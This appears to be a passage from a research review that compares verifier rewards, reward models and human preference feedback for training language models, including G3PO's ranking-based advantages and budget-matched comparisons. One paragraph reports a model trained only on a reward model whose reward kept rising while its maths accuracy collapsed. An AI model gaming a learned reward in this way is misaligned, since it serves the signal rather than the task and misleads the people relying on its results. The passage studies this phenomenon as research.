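On problems that are easy to check, the hybrid gives wrong answers a reward between −0.05 and 0.05 and right answers one between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model sets where each answer falls within its range, so it can separate answers that received the same verdict but can't place a wrong answer above a right one. Simply adding the two rewards gave at most 58.7, hardly better than the verifier alone.

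### Correctness first, preference second

Pronesti and colleagues use a similar idea in their method, G3PO. It ranks the answers in a group by correctness, and then by the score from a model that rates each step of the solution. An answer's advantage depends only on its rank:

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4\,(\text{rank}_i - 1)}{G - 1}$$

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. They get advantages of +2 and +1.43, and the six wrong answers get advantages from +0.86 down to −2. The two best wrong answers therefore become more likely, whereas GRPO would push all six down equally. This helps if the step ratings identify wrong answers that are nearly right, and hurts otherwise.

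G3PO averaged 42.1% on seven maths tests, 4.7 points more than GRPO with the verifier and 5.0 more than GOPO with the step ratings. All three sampled eight rollouts per problem in a single pass, but G3PO made more scoring calls because it used both the verifier and the rating model on every rollout.

Other baselines in the paper also used both signals, so they made as many calls as G3PO. GDPO, which rescales each reward separately before adding them, reached 37.6%. The best of these baselines, GRPO on a weighted sum with 80% of the weight on correctness, reached 39.5%. Matching the calls thus cuts G3PO's lead from 4.7 points to 2.6. Learning from groups with identical verdicts can't explain the remaining lead, because the weighted sum also gives a signal in those groups. But the 2.6 points are uncertain because each method was trained only once.

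G3PO also beat GRPO on medical questions, by 65.2% to 62.7%, and on judging bias in clinical trials, by 59.5% to 57.7%. Pronesti and colleagues tested the baselines with both signals in maths but not in these two areas, so these leads could come from the additional scoring. None of their arms used human comparisons directly.

### Explanations for the remaining differences

How well the training prompts match the test explains a large part of the chat results. When Yin and colleagues kept the reward model but replaced maths problems with chat prompts, the 4-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard score rose from 65.8 to 79.4. Replacing the verifier with the reward model had added only 1.6 points when training on maths problems, but it added 7.8 when training on a broader set of questions, mostly from science and engineering. The choice between verifier and reward model seems to matter more when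 good answers can differ in ways other than correctness. After training on the broader questions, however, scores on two programming tests were about 6 points lower with the reward model than with the verifier.

Better information is a plausible explanation when people know something that the reward leaves out, as in Ant and Enduro. People can also disagree with the true reward without being careless. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, and in some comparisons most of them preferred the robot with the lower true reward because the other looked clumsy. Whether such labels are errors or useful information depends on what the final test measures. A program that generates comparisons from the true reward can't reproduce these labels, so results with synthetic preferences are weak evidence about results with human ones.

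Errors in the reward model matter more as training continues. When Tao and colleagues trained with only the reward model on hard-to-check problems, accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. The reward kept rising for most of that time. They still report 79.6% for this kind of training in their main results, which suggests they used a checkpoint from before the collapse. With easy-to-check problems, accuracy stayed near 80%. Two arms trained for the same number of steps can therefore score about the same or very differently, depending on when the experimenter stops. If the experimenter uses known answers to choose the stopping point, the reward-model arm also benefits somewhat from outcome labels.

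Pronesti and colleagues saw a more immediate failure in medicine. GOPO, trained on step ratings and a reward for correct formatting, produced multiple-choice answers that they couldn't score. On open-ended medical questions, it met 19% of the weighted grading criteria, compared with 45% for GRPO with the verifier. This failure involved only one rating model and one optimizer, but it shows that we can't assume the near tie in maths will hold in other subjects.

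There is less evidence that the two signals differ in how much they encourage exploration. If one signal led a model to discover more kinds of solution, that model should solve more problems when given many attempts. Yin and colleagues trained one model with a verifier and another with a reward model on the same maths problems, and each solved 38.9% of AIME problems within 32 attempts. With one attempt, the verifier-trained model solved 14.3% and the other solved 12.5%. The verifier may therefore have made the model slightly more reliable, but there is no sign that the two signals differed in how far they widened the range of problems a model could solve. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the variety of the model's word choices fell sharply during maths training and less during chat training, but the tasks differed as well as the rewards, so the rewards may not explain the result.

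### Equal human time and equal money

None of these experiments gives human comparisons and outcome rewards equal human time on the same task, which is the comparison a team with a labelling budget would need. A limited search found no study that does. The search did not separately cover equal dollar budgets, but Christiano, Lanchantin, Pronesti, Tao, Yin and their colleagues didn't match money either.

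Some studies have part of what a budget-matched comparison needs. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) describes an experiment that timed people choosing between mushrooms, to see whether a more detailed kind of preference took more effort than ordinary comparisons. Both were kinds of preference feedback, and the experiment had no outcome reward to compare them with. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does include a task reward, but compares it with the same task reward plus a learned human one. Because the second arm includes everything in the first, a better result there would show that human feedback adds something, but not that it is the better use of a budget.

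Christiano and colleagues put the compute for one Atari run at about $25 and the labour for 5,000 comparisons at about $36, using the US minimum wage. If the whole $61 went to compute, an agent trained on the true reward could run for roughly 2.4 times as long. That would favour the true reward, but only because Atari's designers had already written the scoring rules and this estimate excludes the cost of writing them.

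A fairer test would start with a task that has no reward yet. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. An experimenter could give a programmer the same amount of time to write a reward function for backflips, train both robots for the same number of steps, and have people judge the results without knowing which robot is which. For language models, the adjusted arms of the running example would work, since they already match on human hours and label costs.
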